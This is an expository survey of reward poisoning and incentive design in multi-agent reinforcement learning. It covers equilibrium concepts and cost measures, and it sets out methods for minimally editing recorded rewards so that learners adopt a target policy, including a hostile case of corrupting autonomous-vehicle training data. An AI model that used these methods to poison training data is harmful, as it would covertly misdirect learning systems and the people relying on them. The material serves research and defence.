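# Changing rewards to install a chosen equilibrium in multi-agent reinforcement learning

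## Games, learners and the party that changes the payoffs

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, either by trial and error or from records of past play. Each agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the amount depends on what the others do. An outside party that controls the rewards, here called the designer, can change them so that the agents settle on a joint pattern of behavior the designer has chosen. The designer's purposes may be good or bad.

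The prisoner's dilemma is one of the smallest games in which a party that can change the payoffs has a reason to intervene. Two prisoners each choose to stay silent or to betray the other. The rewards below are the losses from *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) with the sign flipped. The row prisoner's reward is listed first.

| | Silent | Betray |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −2, −2 | −5, −1 |
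| **Betray** | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Each prisoner's reward is exactly 1 higher for betraying than for staying silent, whatever the other does. So both betray and get −4 each, although both would prefer the −2 they would each get if both stayed silent. The unchanged table is the original game. The designer wants both prisoners to stay silent, so "both silent" is the target profile (in a game with many states and periods, the target policy). Installing the target means changing the rewards so that it becomes the equilibrium the learners will reach.

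### Single moves and sequences of moves

In a normal-form game, all players move once, at the same time. Each of $n$ players picks an action $a_i$ from a list of $A$ actions, and the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines a reward $R_i(a)$ for every player $i$. The symbol $a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of everyone except player $i$. In the prisoner's dilemma, $n=2$ and $A=2$. Players may also choose their actions at random, which is called a mixed strategy, and their expected rewards are then averages of the table's entries, weighted by probability. For example, if both prisoners toss fair coins, each expects a reward of $(-2-5-1-4)/4=-3$.

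A Markov game lasts $H$ periods. In period $h$, the players observe a state $s$ and choose a joint action $a$. Each player $i$ then receives a reward $R_{i,h}(s,a)$, and the game moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ specifies what every player does in each state and period. A Markov game with one state and one period is a normal-form game.

In a sequence of moves the immediate reward is a poor guide, because an action also affects which state comes next. The Q function adds the two together:

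$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,a)=R_{i,h}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s').$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s')$ is the total reward player $i$ expects from the next period on if everyone follows $\pi$, and it is zero after the last period. For a fixed state and period, the Q values of the joint actions form a payoff table called the stage game.

Suppose the prisoners may face the dilemma twice. If both stay silent the first time, the prosecutor drops the case. Otherwise they play again, both betray, and each loses another 4. In the first-period stage game, a prisoner then receives −2 for mutual silence, −9 for silence against a betrayer, −5 for betraying a silent partner and −8 for mutual betrayal. Silence is now the best reply to silence, although the first-period rewards are unchanged. A designer can thus change what players do early by changing their later rewards.

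### Kinds of equilibrium

A joint action $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone:

$$R_i(a^*_i,a^*_{-i})\ \ge\ R_i(a_i,a^*_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i.$$

For mixed strategies, the same inequality applies to expected rewards. In the original dilemma, mutual betrayal is a Nash equilibrium because a prisoner who switches alone to silence drops from −4 to −5. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, since switching alone to betrayal raises a prisoner's reward from −2 to −1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a Nash equilibrium in terms of learning, as a point where one more step of policy improvement by any single agent changes nothing.

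A strict Nash equilibrium is one from which every player loses by deviating alone:

$$R_i(a^*_i,a^*_{-i})\ >\ R_i(a_i,a^*_{-i})\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } a_i\neq a^*_i.$$

Mutual betrayal is also a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets 1 less. Strictness matters to a designer because an indifferent player has no reason to stick to the equilibrium.

A dominant-strategy equilibrium asks for more. Each player's action must be best whatever the others do, and not merely when they play their own part:

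$$R_i(a^*_i,a_{-i})\ \ge\ R_i(a_i,a_{-i})+\iota\quad\text{for every } i,\ a_i\neq a^*_i \text{ and } a_{-i}.$$

The margin $\iota>0$ is the smallest amount by which the target action must beat its alternatives after the change. In the original dilemma, betrayal dominates with any margin up to 1. A player with a dominant action doesn't need to predict what its opponents will do, because it only has to avoid actions that are worse in every case.

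A strict Nash equilibrium need not consist of dominant strategies. Suppose the designer lowers the reward for betraying a silent partner from −1 to −2.5 and changes nothing else. Mutual silence becomes a strict Nash equilibrium, because a player whose partner stays silent now gets −2 for silence and −2.5 for betrayal. But silence is not dominant, because a player whose partner betrays still gets −5 for silence and −4 for betrayal. Mutual betrayal therefore remains a strict Nash equilibrium.

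A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions, as if a mediator drew one and told each player its part. The condition is that no player would do better by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}[R_i(a)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}[R_i(a'_i,a_{-i})]\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } a'_i.$$

In the half-repaired dilemma, a coin toss that decides between mutual silence and mutual betrayal is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because obeying it yields −3 on average, while always staying silent yields −3.5 and always betraying yields −3.25. In the original dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is constant mutual betrayal, since a player who would sometimes stay silent gains 1 each of those times by committing to betray. By the same argument, any dominant-strategy equilibrium with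 a positive margin is the game's only coarse correlated equilibrium.

For Markov games the standard concept is the Markov perfect equilibrium, a policy that is an equilibrium of the stage game at every state and period:

$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\pi_h(s))\ \ge\ Q^{\pi}_{i,h}\big(s,(a_i,\pi_{-i,h}(s))\big)\quad\text{for every } i,\ a_i,\ s \text{ and } h.$$

In the two-period dilemma, this forces mutual betrayal whenever a second round takes place, while the first round allows either mutual silence or mutual betrayal. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) reject the alternative of writing the whole Markov game as one huge normal-form game and looking for its Nash equilibria. That approach allows extra equilibria that depend on commitments about stage games that play never reaches, and they consider such commitments unrealistic for learning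 agents. The strict and dominant versions of the equilibrium extend to Markov games by replacing rewards with Q values.

### Why several learners are harder to steer than one

A single agent in a fixed environment has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. To mislead that agent, an attacker has to make the target policy optimal for it. *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games* (Wu, 2024) lists the ways this account fails when there are several agents.

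In the half-repaired dilemma, silence is the best reply to silence and the worst reply to betrayal. Each prisoner's optimal action therefore depends on what the other does, so there is no single ranking of actions in which to move the target up.

A game may also have several equilibria with different values. The half-repaired dilemma has three: mutual silence at −2 each, mutual betrayal at −4 each, and a mixed one in which each prisoner stays silent with probability 2/3 and expects −3. A designer who stops there has made the target a possible outcome but has not guaranteed it. Most work on the problem therefore requires the target to be the *unique* equilibrium of the changed game. Uniqueness is a much stronger requirement than stability, and much of the mathematics is devoted to achieving it.

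The only equilibrium may also be mixed. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At each of the four joint actions, one player would gain by switching, so in the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner that can only represent deterministic policies will cycle through the four outcomes with its opponent for as long as it runs, a problem that does not arise with a single agent.

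A target is of little use to the designer if the learners cannot find it or carry it out, and Wu counts this as a separate constraint on what to install. Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute, and a coarse correlated equilibrium may require players to share a signal.

### Learning from records

An offline learner estimates the game and computes a policy from a fixed dataset of past episodes, without playing while it learns. Each episode lists states, joint actions and rewards. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, McMahan and colleagues, each learner sees everyone's actions but only its own rewards.

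The simplest estimate of a reward is the average of the recorded values for that state, period and joint action. Since finite data are noisy, careful learners put a confidence interval around the average:

$$|R_{i,h}(s,a)-\hat R_{i,h}(s,a)|\le\rho_h(s,a),\qquad \rho_h(s,a)\propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average and $N_h(s,a)$ counts the records behind it. The estimated transition probabilities get a similar allowance. The plausible games are all the games that fit inside these bounds. A pessimistic learner might solve the game at the low end of the intervals and an optimistic one the game at the high end. A designer who does not know which kind it faces can still succeed by making the target the equilibrium of every plausible game.

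If the radius is $2/\sqrt{N}$, for illustration, then with 100 records of each joint action in the original dilemma, every average is uncertain by 0.2 in either direction, and betrayal beats silence by at least 0.6 in every plausible game. With nine records of each, the radius is about 0.67, and silence beats betrayal in some plausible games. The designer therefore has to make larger changes to be sure of the result when there is less data.

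Coverage describes which combinations of state and joint action appear in the dataset in each period. Under full coverage, every combination appears in every period. If a combination is missing, the designer has no recorded reward to alter, and learners differ in what they assume about that combination.

The designer in this setting reads the whole dataset before the learners do and rewrites the rewards, usually within some known range $[-b,b]$, but leaves the recorded states and actions unchanged. It does not need to know the learning algorithm, but it needs some idea of how wide the learners' intervals are. This much access would fit a party that hosts or distributes the data better than one that can only insert a few false records.

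### Learning during play

A no-regret learner starts without any knowledge of the game and adapts round by round. Its regret after $T$ rounds compares what it earned with what the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)=\max_{a_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[R^t_i(a_i,a^t_{-i})-R^t_i(a^t)\big],$$

where $a^t$ is the joint action in round $t$ and $R^t$ the rewards then in force. "No-regret" means that this total grows more slowly than $T$, so that average regret shrinks to zero. Ma and colleagues assume growth of order $T^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha<1$. Their simulated players use EXP3.P, an algorithm that needs only the player's own reward after each round and achieves $\alpha=1/2$.

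In the original dilemma, a prisoner's regret is the number of rounds in which it stayed silent, since each one left it exactly 1 worse off than betraying would have. So no-regret prisoners can stay silent only in a vanishing share of rounds. The designer plans to change the payoffs so that silence dominates. Regret then grows with every betrayal, so no-regret prisoners can betray only in a vanishing share of rounds.

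Regret holds the other players' past actions fixed, even though they would have reacted had this player behaved differently, so it doesn't fully capture what would have happened. No-regret play guarantees that the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as Garrido-Merchán explains, but it does not in general lead to a Nash equilibrium. The set of coarse correlated equilibria may be large, but if the target is its only member, the designer can predict where play will go without knowing which no-regret algorithm each player is running.

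In the basic version of this setting, the designer knows the original game, the number of players, the actions available to them and the regret rate $\alpha$. Before each round it commits to a complete payoff table, which it cannot change after seeing what the players do. The players then act, and each receives its changed reward without seeing the others' actions or rewards.

*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023), by Wu, McMahan and colleagues, studies a case with less learning. The designer gives two players an exact payoff table, so they have no statistical uncertainty about the game. The designer can change the rewards but not the transition probabilities.

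### What a change costs

If rewards could change for free, nearly any target would be easy. The designer therefore tries to keep the changes small, and there are two quite different ways to add them up. The one-time cost counts every change to a table, whether or not anyone ever plays the entry:

$$\sum_a\sum_i |R_i(a)-R^{\circ}_i(a)|,$$

with $R^{\circ}$ the original rewards. For a dataset, the sum runs over all recorded rewards instead. The play cost counts only the changes that players actually meet:

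$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i |R^t_i(a^t)-R^{\circ}_i(a^t)|.$$

The two can come apart completely. Here is the changed dilemma that Ma and colleagues obtain with their redesign algorithm:

| | Silent | Betray |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −2, −2 | −1.5, −2.5 |
| **Betray** | −2.5, −1.5 | −4, −4 |

Silence now earns 0.5 more than betrayal against a silent partner and 2.5 more against a betrayer, so it is the dominant strategy. In each of the two outcomes where exactly one prisoner betrays, the designer changed the silent prisoner's payoff by 3.5 and the betrayer's by 1.5, for a one-time cost of 10. Making the same change to a dataset with 100 records of each joint action would cost 1,000, because changing an average payoff requires changing the records used to compute it. The play cost is 5 in any round where exactly one prisoner betrays and zero in every other round, so the designer pays nothing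 more once both prisoners have learned to stay silent.

One-time cost is the right measure when the designer edits a published table or a stored dataset, where each altered entry takes effort or risks discovery, while play cost suits a designer who pays subsidies and collects fines during play. Play cost can be low even when the game has changed substantially. In the example, the designer's influence comes entirely from entries that the players learn to avoid.

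### Good and bad designers

Ma and colleagues give a benign example in which two farmers share a pasture. Each may graze up to 15 sheep, and the price of a sheep is $\sqrt{30-x}$, where $x$ is the total number grazing. Without intervention, each farmer grazes 12 and earns about 29.4. If each grazed 10, both would earn about 31.6, but either could then gain by adding sheep. A designer who makes grazing 10 sheep each the equilibrium leaves both farmers better off.

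Wu and colleagues, in their paper on general-sum datasets, imagine a hostile third party that interferes with traffic so that autonomous vehicles behave abnormally. The vehicles' learning algorithms would respond correctly to the rewards they received, but those rewards would be wrong, with no obvious sign of the problem.

The calculation is the same in both cases, and sometimes the target is too. In the original telling of the dilemma above, the designer is a mafia boss who wants the prisoners to keep quiet. The prisoners do better this way (−2 rather than −4), but a prosecutor would still consider it sabotage. These examples are all motivating stories. The evidence that such designs work comes mostly from theorems and simulations on small games, not from incidents in deployed systems.

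### Where the problem comes from

The oldest related field is mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people with private information produce a desired outcome. The part of it closest to this topic is k-implementation, in which an outsider promises payments on top of an existing game. Work on policy teaching, beginning with Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes in 2008, applied the idea to a single agent in a sequential environment. An interested party adjusts the agent's rewards so that it adopts a desired policy. From 2019 on, security researchers studied much the same operation as an attack, called reward poisoning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists that literature along with variants that corrupt actions or the environment's dynamics.

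Multi-agent papers followed from 2021, starting with Ma and colleagues' work on repeated play. Later papers studied datasets from games with any number of players, then datasets from two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and then exactly known zero-sum games with mixed targets. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents that learn while playing a Markov game. A parallel literature on designing incentives for games has benign aims, and includes *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026). Security researchers have since begun to describe their own work in more neutral terms. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a new administrator who takes over an existing system and wants its members to behave differently. The new rewards must come from a short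 fixed list, such as letter grades or whole-dollar wages.

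## Choosing which kind of equilibrium to install

After picking a target, the designer has to decide what kind of equilibrium to make it. The choice depends mostly on how much the designer is willing to assume about the learners, and assuming less means having to control more of the payoff table. A dominant-strategy equilibrium works on any learner that avoids actions that are worse whatever the others do. A strict Nash equilibrium works only if each learner also expects the others to play their parts. A mixed equilibrium requires learners to randomize in exactly the right proportions, even though they are indifferent between the actions they mix.

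### When a strict equilibrium has rivals

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first published in 2004) describes a coordination problem in which two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of that provider's reward.

| | Fast | Slow |
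|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the designer wants the row agent on the fast provider and the column agent on the slow one. This is already a strict Nash equilibrium, because the row agent would drop from 6 to 2 by switching alone, and the column agent from 4 to 3. The opposite assignment is just as stable, and two identical learners are as likely to reach one as the other. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each agent picks the fast provider with probability 4/5. The agents then choose the same provider 68% of the time and expect 3.6 each, less than the 4 or 6 each would get in the other two equilibria.

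As in the half-repaired dilemma, making the target a strict equilibrium does not rule out other equilibria. The designer could check directly that the target is the only equilibrium, but Han and colleagues consider this difficult and install strict dominance instead. They acknowledge that strict dominance is a stronger condition than uniqueness. In their two-by-two counterexample, the column player has a dominant action and the row player has a single best reply to it, so only one equilibrium exists. The row player would be indifferent if the column player chose the other action, so the row player's action is not strictly dominant. The lowest-cost design with strict dominance may therefore cost more than the lowest-cost design with a unique Nash equilibrium.

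Two-player zero-sum games are much easier. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on zero-sum datasets, prove that a pure profile is the unique Nash equilibrium exactly when it is strict. Han and colleagues extend this to coarse correlated equilibria. Let $V$ be what player 1 wins from player 2 at the target. Strictness means that player 1 gets less than $V$ if it deviates alone, and more than $V$ if player 2 deviates alone. In any coarse correlated equilibrium, player 1 must average at least $V$, because committing to its target action would guarantee that much. Player 2 can likewise hold the average to at most $V$, so the average is exactly $V$. If player 2 ever left its target action, player 1 could average more than $V$ by committing to its own, which contradicts equilibrium. Player 2 therefore always plays its target action, and so does player 1 by the same reasoning. Conversely, if a player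 can deviate from the target without changing its payoff, the game has at least one more equilibrium.

The zero-sum requirement restricts which rewards can work. A single number determines both players' rewards, and it has to fall when player 1 deviates and rise when player 2 does. Han and colleagues conclude that the designer needs at least three reward levels, so a unique pure equilibrium is possible in a game with wins, losses and ties, but not in one with only wins and losses. In general-sum games, two levels are enough, a high reward for playing the target action and a low one for any other action.

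### Learners that reach only coarse correlated equilibria

Even a unique Nash equilibrium may not be enough in a general-sum game, because many learning algorithms don't look for Nash equilibria. Computing one is PPAD-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) gives this as a reason research has centred on coarse correlated equilibria instead. Liu and Lai, in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if some other approximate coarse correlated equilibrium never uses the attacker's target actions, the learners may settle there, and the number of rounds spent off target then grows in proportion to $T$.

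This can happen in a modified rock-paper-scissors. A win pays 4, a tie 3 and a loss −4, and a player can also sit out, which always pays 2. A player who plays while the opponent sits out gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to sit out, and it is strict. Mixing rock, paper and scissors equally is not an equilibrium, because it earns only 1 against an opponent who does the same, and sitting out earns 2. If a mediator picks rock, paper or scissors at random and tells both players to use it, they tie every time and get 3 each. A player who committed to rock in advance while the other obeyed would average 1, and one who committed to sitting out would get 2. Obeying the mediator is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though neither player ever sits out, which is the target.

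Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, give the exact condition for excluding all such rivals. A pure target $a^*$ is the only coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if there are positive weights $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$, fixed for the whole game, such that

$$\sum_{i}\gamma_i\,\big[R_i(a)-R_i(a^*_i,a_{-i})\big]<0\quad\text{for every } a\neq a^*.$$

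Each bracket is what player $i$ gains by playing its part of $a$ instead of its target action. Dominance requires every player who is off target to lose, whereas this condition lets one of them gain as long as the others lose more.

In the modified game, with equal weights, the sum is 2 when both players choose rock, so the condition fails. Lowering the reward for a tie from 3 to 1.9 brings that sum to −0.2. Outcomes with a winner already satisfied the condition, because the winner gets 2 more than it would by sitting out and the loser gets 6 less. Sitting out is now the only coarse correlated equilibrium, even though a win still gives twice the reward. This requires one-time changes to the rewards totaling 6.6, while making sitting out dominant would require more than 12.

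The gap can be much wider, as in an example from Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg. Two drivers each choose between paying $c$ to park and parking illegally at one of $m$ spots around a loop. An inspector starts at a random spot, goes around the loop, and fines the first offender $t$. If $t>c$, both drivers paying is a strict Nash equilibrium, because the inspector always finds a lone offender. But if $t<2c$, both parking illegally at random spots is also an equilibrium, since each then loses only $t/2$ on average. If $t>2c$, both paying is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Making paying dominant requires $t>mc$, because a driver who parks just beyond the other offender is fined with probability only $1/m$. With ten spots, a fine slightly above $2c$ is enough to make paying the only coarse correlated equilibrium, but making it dominant takes a fine above $10c$.

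Dominance is still attractive when the designer knows little about the learners, because the margin $\iota$ limits how often they play other actions. A player who deviates from a dominant target action in a share $p$ of rounds could gain at least $p\iota$ per round on average by always playing it. If the learners reach a coarse correlated equilibrium only to within an error $\varepsilon$, each therefore deviates from its target action in at most a share $\varepsilon/\iota$ of rounds.

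### Counting the conditions

The number of inequalities in each case is calculated directly from the definitions, not taken from the papers.

| What the target must be | Inequalities | With $A=2$, $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Nash equilibrium | $n(A-1)$ | 10 |
| Only coarse correlated equilibrium | $A^n-1$, plus a choice of weights | 1,023 |
| Dominant-strategy equilibrium | $n(A-1)A^{n-1}$ | 5,120 |

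For a strict Nash equilibrium, each player's target action has to beat its $A-1$ alternatives when everyone else plays their target actions. For dominance, it has to beat them against all $A^{n-1}$ combinations of the others' actions. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on general-sum datasets, give the number of comparisons as $(A-1)A^{n-1}$, which is the count for a single player. In a Markov game, these comparisons apply at every state and period.

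With ten players and two actions each, the payoff table has 10,240 entries. Making the target actions dominant constrains all of them, while making them a strict Nash equilibrium constrains only 20. A designer who can alter only part of the table may therefore be unable to make the target actions dominant.

More inequalities do not necessarily make the calculation harder, though. Han and colleagues split the dominance problem into separate smaller problems, one for each player and each combination of the other players' actions. It is also easy to check whether dominance is possible in a one-shot game. If rewards must stay within $[-b,b]$, Wu and colleagues show that dominance is possible with any margin up to $2b$, since the designer can set the reward for every target action to $b$ and for every other action to $-b$. For a strict equilibrium in a zero-sum game, the limit is $b$, because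 three values separated by the margin must fit in the same range.

### Mixed targets

A mixed equilibrium cannot be strict because each player must be indifferent among the actions it mixes. Some of the equilibrium inequalities therefore become equations, and a small error in the rewards can move the equilibrium. The payoff matrix must satisfy further conditions for the equilibrium to be unique.

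No-regret learners make mixed equilibria harder to install. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a unique coarse correlated equilibrium can be mixed only if exactly two players randomize, each over two actions, in a game like matching pennies. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, the players might choose each action a third of the time and still tie in every round. The designer can fix how often each action is played in this game, but not which combinations occur. Wu notes that no-regret learners can still find an approximate Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

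Monderer and Tennenholtz use private messages to get around the indifference. An outside party draws a joint action from the target distribution, tells each player only its own part, and promises a large payment to anyone who obeys when somebody else does not. This makes obeying a dominant strategy. If the target was already a mixed equilibrium, everyone obeys and the outside party pays nothing. But the method needs a trusted channel to the players, which a designer who only edits a dataset doesn't have.

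### The price of a target when payments can only be added

These private messages extend a more basic scheme that Monderer and Tennenholtz call k-implementation. An outsider wants to influence a game and can do so only by promising the players extra payments that depend on what everyone does. It cannot fine them, forbid actions or change the rules. The players know the game and trust the outsider to pay, and the outsider sees their actions. The only other assumption is that no player uses a dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

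The letter $k$ is the most that the outsider might actually have to pay. For a single target profile, the smallest achievable $k$ is the sum of each player's largest gain from deviating alone:

$$k(a^*)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a_i}\big[R_i(a_i,a^*_{-i})-R_i(a^*)\big].$$

Paying for a non-target action only makes it more tempting, so the outsider should attach every promise to a target action. For each combination of the others' actions, the promise has to cover whatever the player could gain by choosing another action. Most of these promises apply only when another player has left the target. Once the target actions are dominant, nobody leaves, so those promises can be as large as necessary and cost nothing. The outsider pays only the amounts promised at the target.

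In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner gains 1 by betraying a silent partner, so the price of mutual silence is 1 + 1 = 2. The outsider can promise each prisoner 1 if both stay silent, and promise 2 to a prisoner who stays silent while the other betrays:

| | Silent | Betray |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −1, −1 | −3, −1 |
| **Betray** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Silence now ties with betrayal against a silent partner and beats it by 1 against a betrayer. This is enough for players who avoid dominated actions, but it may not be for learners, because the game still has a Nash equilibrium in which one prisoner betrays and the other stays silent. To remove this equilibrium, the outsider has to add a margin $\iota$ to each payment for mutual silence, which raises the total payment to $2+2\iota$.

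If the target is already a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating alone, so every term in the formula is zero and the price is zero. The outsider still has to promise payments, but only for outcomes that won't occur. In the service-provider game, it promises the row agent 10 if both agents choose the fast provider and the column agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The row agent then prefers the fast provider whatever the column agent does, and the column agent prefers the slow one whatever the row agent does. This eliminates the other equilibria, and the outsider pays nothing because the agents choose different providers.

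The free promise carries a risk of collusion, which Monderer and Tennenholtz list among the open problems. If both agents in this example choose the fast provider, they collect 16 between them, against 10 at the target, so agents who can share the money would both choose it. Promises of 1 and 4 would also have been enough for dominance, and the agents would then gain nothing jointly from colluding. A technical failure could also trigger a payment the outsider never expected to make.

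Private information can make the scheme impossible. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which the best action depends on something only the player knows, while the outsider sees only the action. No promised payments work, because they would have to favor one action by at least 7 and also favor the other by at least 1. *Compensation Design* (2026) also treats private costs as the main obstacle. When costs are known, the outsider can pay each chosen participant its cost plus a small bonus and exclude everyone else, which makes the chosen group the unique dominant outcome.

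An outsider who would accept any of several outcomes might pay less, but Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard in this case to decide whether a given budget is enough. *Game Implementation* (2022) conjectures, without proof, that the problem is in NP, which would make solutions easy to check.

*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) applies the price formula to a city that wants a robotaxi company and a transit operator to run their services in a socially desirable way. The city's payment is the sum of the two operators' gains from deviating, so the city does not have to predict which of several equilibria the operators would reach under each possible policy. Finding each gain is a large optimization problem, so Li and colleagues compute bounds that guarantee a sufficient payment. In their Manhattan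 case study, the main source of conflict between private and public aims changes with congestion. The model describes a future market, since centrally controlled robotaxi fleets still operate on a limited scale.

In other recent papers, the players make the payments themselves. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), they choose and finance the payments, so each promise also has to be worthwhile for the player who makes it. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) requires the players' payments to balance. Without enforcement, a player could withdraw its promised payments and then deviate, so the paper adds a mediator who makes the promises binding.

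### What changes when the designer can also lower rewards

In k-implementation, the designer can only raise payoffs. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) instead has the players in a prisoner's dilemma of any size sign contracts that can only reduce their payoffs, and the reductions are set so that signing is a dominant strategy. Most work on reward changes lets the designer raise or lower rewards.

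In repeated play, Ma and colleagues' redesigned dilemma, which lowers the reward for betraying a silent partner, costs the designer nothing in any round where both prisoners stay silent. An outsider who can only offer payments must pay at least 2 in each of those rounds, or at least $2T$ over $T$ rounds if the prisoners always stay silent. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025), which combines payments with control over the players' information, also finds that for some games no scheme works unless the average payment per round stays above zero.

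Wu observes that a design that leaves the target's rewards unchanged is what Monderer and Tennenholtz call a 0-implementation. The comparison is not exact, because their players know the game and can go straight to the target. Learners have to try the other actions first, which adds to the play cost.

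## Changing rewards in recorded data to install a dominant-strategy equilibrium

In k-implementation, a player who meets the conditions collects real money. A designer who edits a dataset changes only the rewards that learners estimate from it, not the rewards they receive in play. If two prisoners conclude from altered records that betrayal is worse than silence, both will stay silent, although either would still gain 1 more by betraying in actual play. Wu and colleagues' paper on general-sum datasets shows how to calculate small changes to the recorded rewards that make a chosen policy a dominant-strategy equilibrium for any number of players.

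The effect depends on the learners training only on the recorded data. A prisoner who kept learning after deployment would receive the original rewards and could discover that betrayal brings a higher reward.

### What the designer needs to know about the learners

The designer can read the whole dataset and change any reward in it, but doesn't know the learners' algorithms or settings. Wu and colleagues assume only that each learner solves some plausible game, which may differ between learners, and plays that game's dominant-strategy equilibrium if it has one with margin $\iota$. The designer therefore makes the target dominant in every plausible game.

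Many algorithms estimate Q values directly, without building a model of the game. They subtract a penalty where data are scarce (optimistic algorithms add a bonus instead) and compute an equilibrium of the adjusted stage game, working back from the last period. Wu and colleagues prove that such a learner still ends up with the Q values of a plausible game, as long as its penalties and bonuses are small enough. The proof treats each adjustment as a change to the game. A learner that subtracts 0.2 from the value of a joint action gets the same result as one that makes no adjustment but plays a game where that reward is 0.2 lower. That lower reward is plausible if the reward's confidence interval extends at least 0.2 to either side of the average.

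The designer should therefore use a high estimate of the width of the learners' intervals. If the estimate is too low, a very cautious or very optimistic learner may solve a game outside the plausible set, and the guarantee no longer applies to that learner.

These results are theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment in which a learning algorithm trained on changed data. An appendix describes Python code for solving example problems but gives no results from it. Wu's dissertation includes experiments on repeated play and on two kinds of zero-sum game, but none on this setting. The theorems also assume a finite table of states and actions, so they don't cover neural networks that generalize from one state to another.

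The learners must also be able to see one another's actions, because otherwise a player may reach the wrong conclusion about whether its target action is dominant. Seeing the other players' rewards would not help, since a player can confirm dominance from its own rewards.

### Why the designer cannot treat each learner separately

A designer could simply apply an existing single-agent method to each learner in turn. Wu and colleagues use a small game to show why this wastes effort:

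| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Action 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The designer wants both players to choose action 1. This is already the dominant-strategy equilibrium, because each player earns a reward 1 higher from action 1 than from action 2, whatever the other player does. With plenty of data and a required margin below 1, the designer does not need to change any rewards.

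A single-agent method ignores the other player's action, so in its data the reward for action 1 is sometimes 3 and sometimes 1, while the reward for action 2 is sometimes 2 and sometimes 0. Which action looks better then depends on how often each joint action appears. Suppose both players choose action 1 in 10 records, both choose action 2 in 10, and each mixed outcome appears in 90. For each player, action 1 averages 1.2 and action 2 averages 1.8. To put action 1 ahead by 0.5, the designer would have to shift the difference by 1.1. Each average comes from 100 records, so this would require reward changes totaling 110 per player, or 220 for both, even though the target action was already dominant.

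The unnecessary reward changes in this example arise because some joint actions are recorded more often than others. If all four were equally common, the averages would be 2 and 1, and a single-agent method that compared averages would also change nothing. Wu and colleagues say that their approach can require significantly smaller reward changes than separate attacks, but they do not measure the difference on any dataset.

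Separate attacks can also fail by changing the rewards too little. In a prisoner's dilemma dataset with 90 records of mutual silence, 90 of mutual betrayal and 10 of each mixed outcome, silence averages −2.3 and betrayal −3.7, so a single-agent method meant to promote silence would leave the data unchanged. But learners who see the joint actions would still betray, because betrayal yields 1 more than silence whatever the partner does.

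The 220 would be worthwhile, however, if the players in the first game really saw only their own actions and rewards, because they would then prefer action 2 even though action 1 is dominant. Wu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover learners with so little information.

### From averages to intervals

The simplest version of the problem is a one-shot game in which the learners take the average of the recorded rewards at face value. Wu and colleagues call such learners unrealistic, but use them to explain the method. Let $r_i^{(k)}$ be player $i$'s reward in record $k$, $\tilde r_i^{(k)}$ the changed reward, and $\tilde R_i(a)$ the average changed reward for joint action $a$. The designer solves

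$$\min_{\tilde r}\ \sum_{i,k}\big|\tilde r_i^{(k)}-r_i^{(k)}\big|$$

subject to

$$\tilde R_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\ \ge\ \tilde R_i(a_i,a_{-i})+\iota\quad\text{for every } i,\ a_i\neq a_i^* \text{ and } a_{-i},$$

with every changed reward between $-b$ and $b$. The inequality is the definition of dominance with margin $\iota$, applied to the averages the learners will compute.

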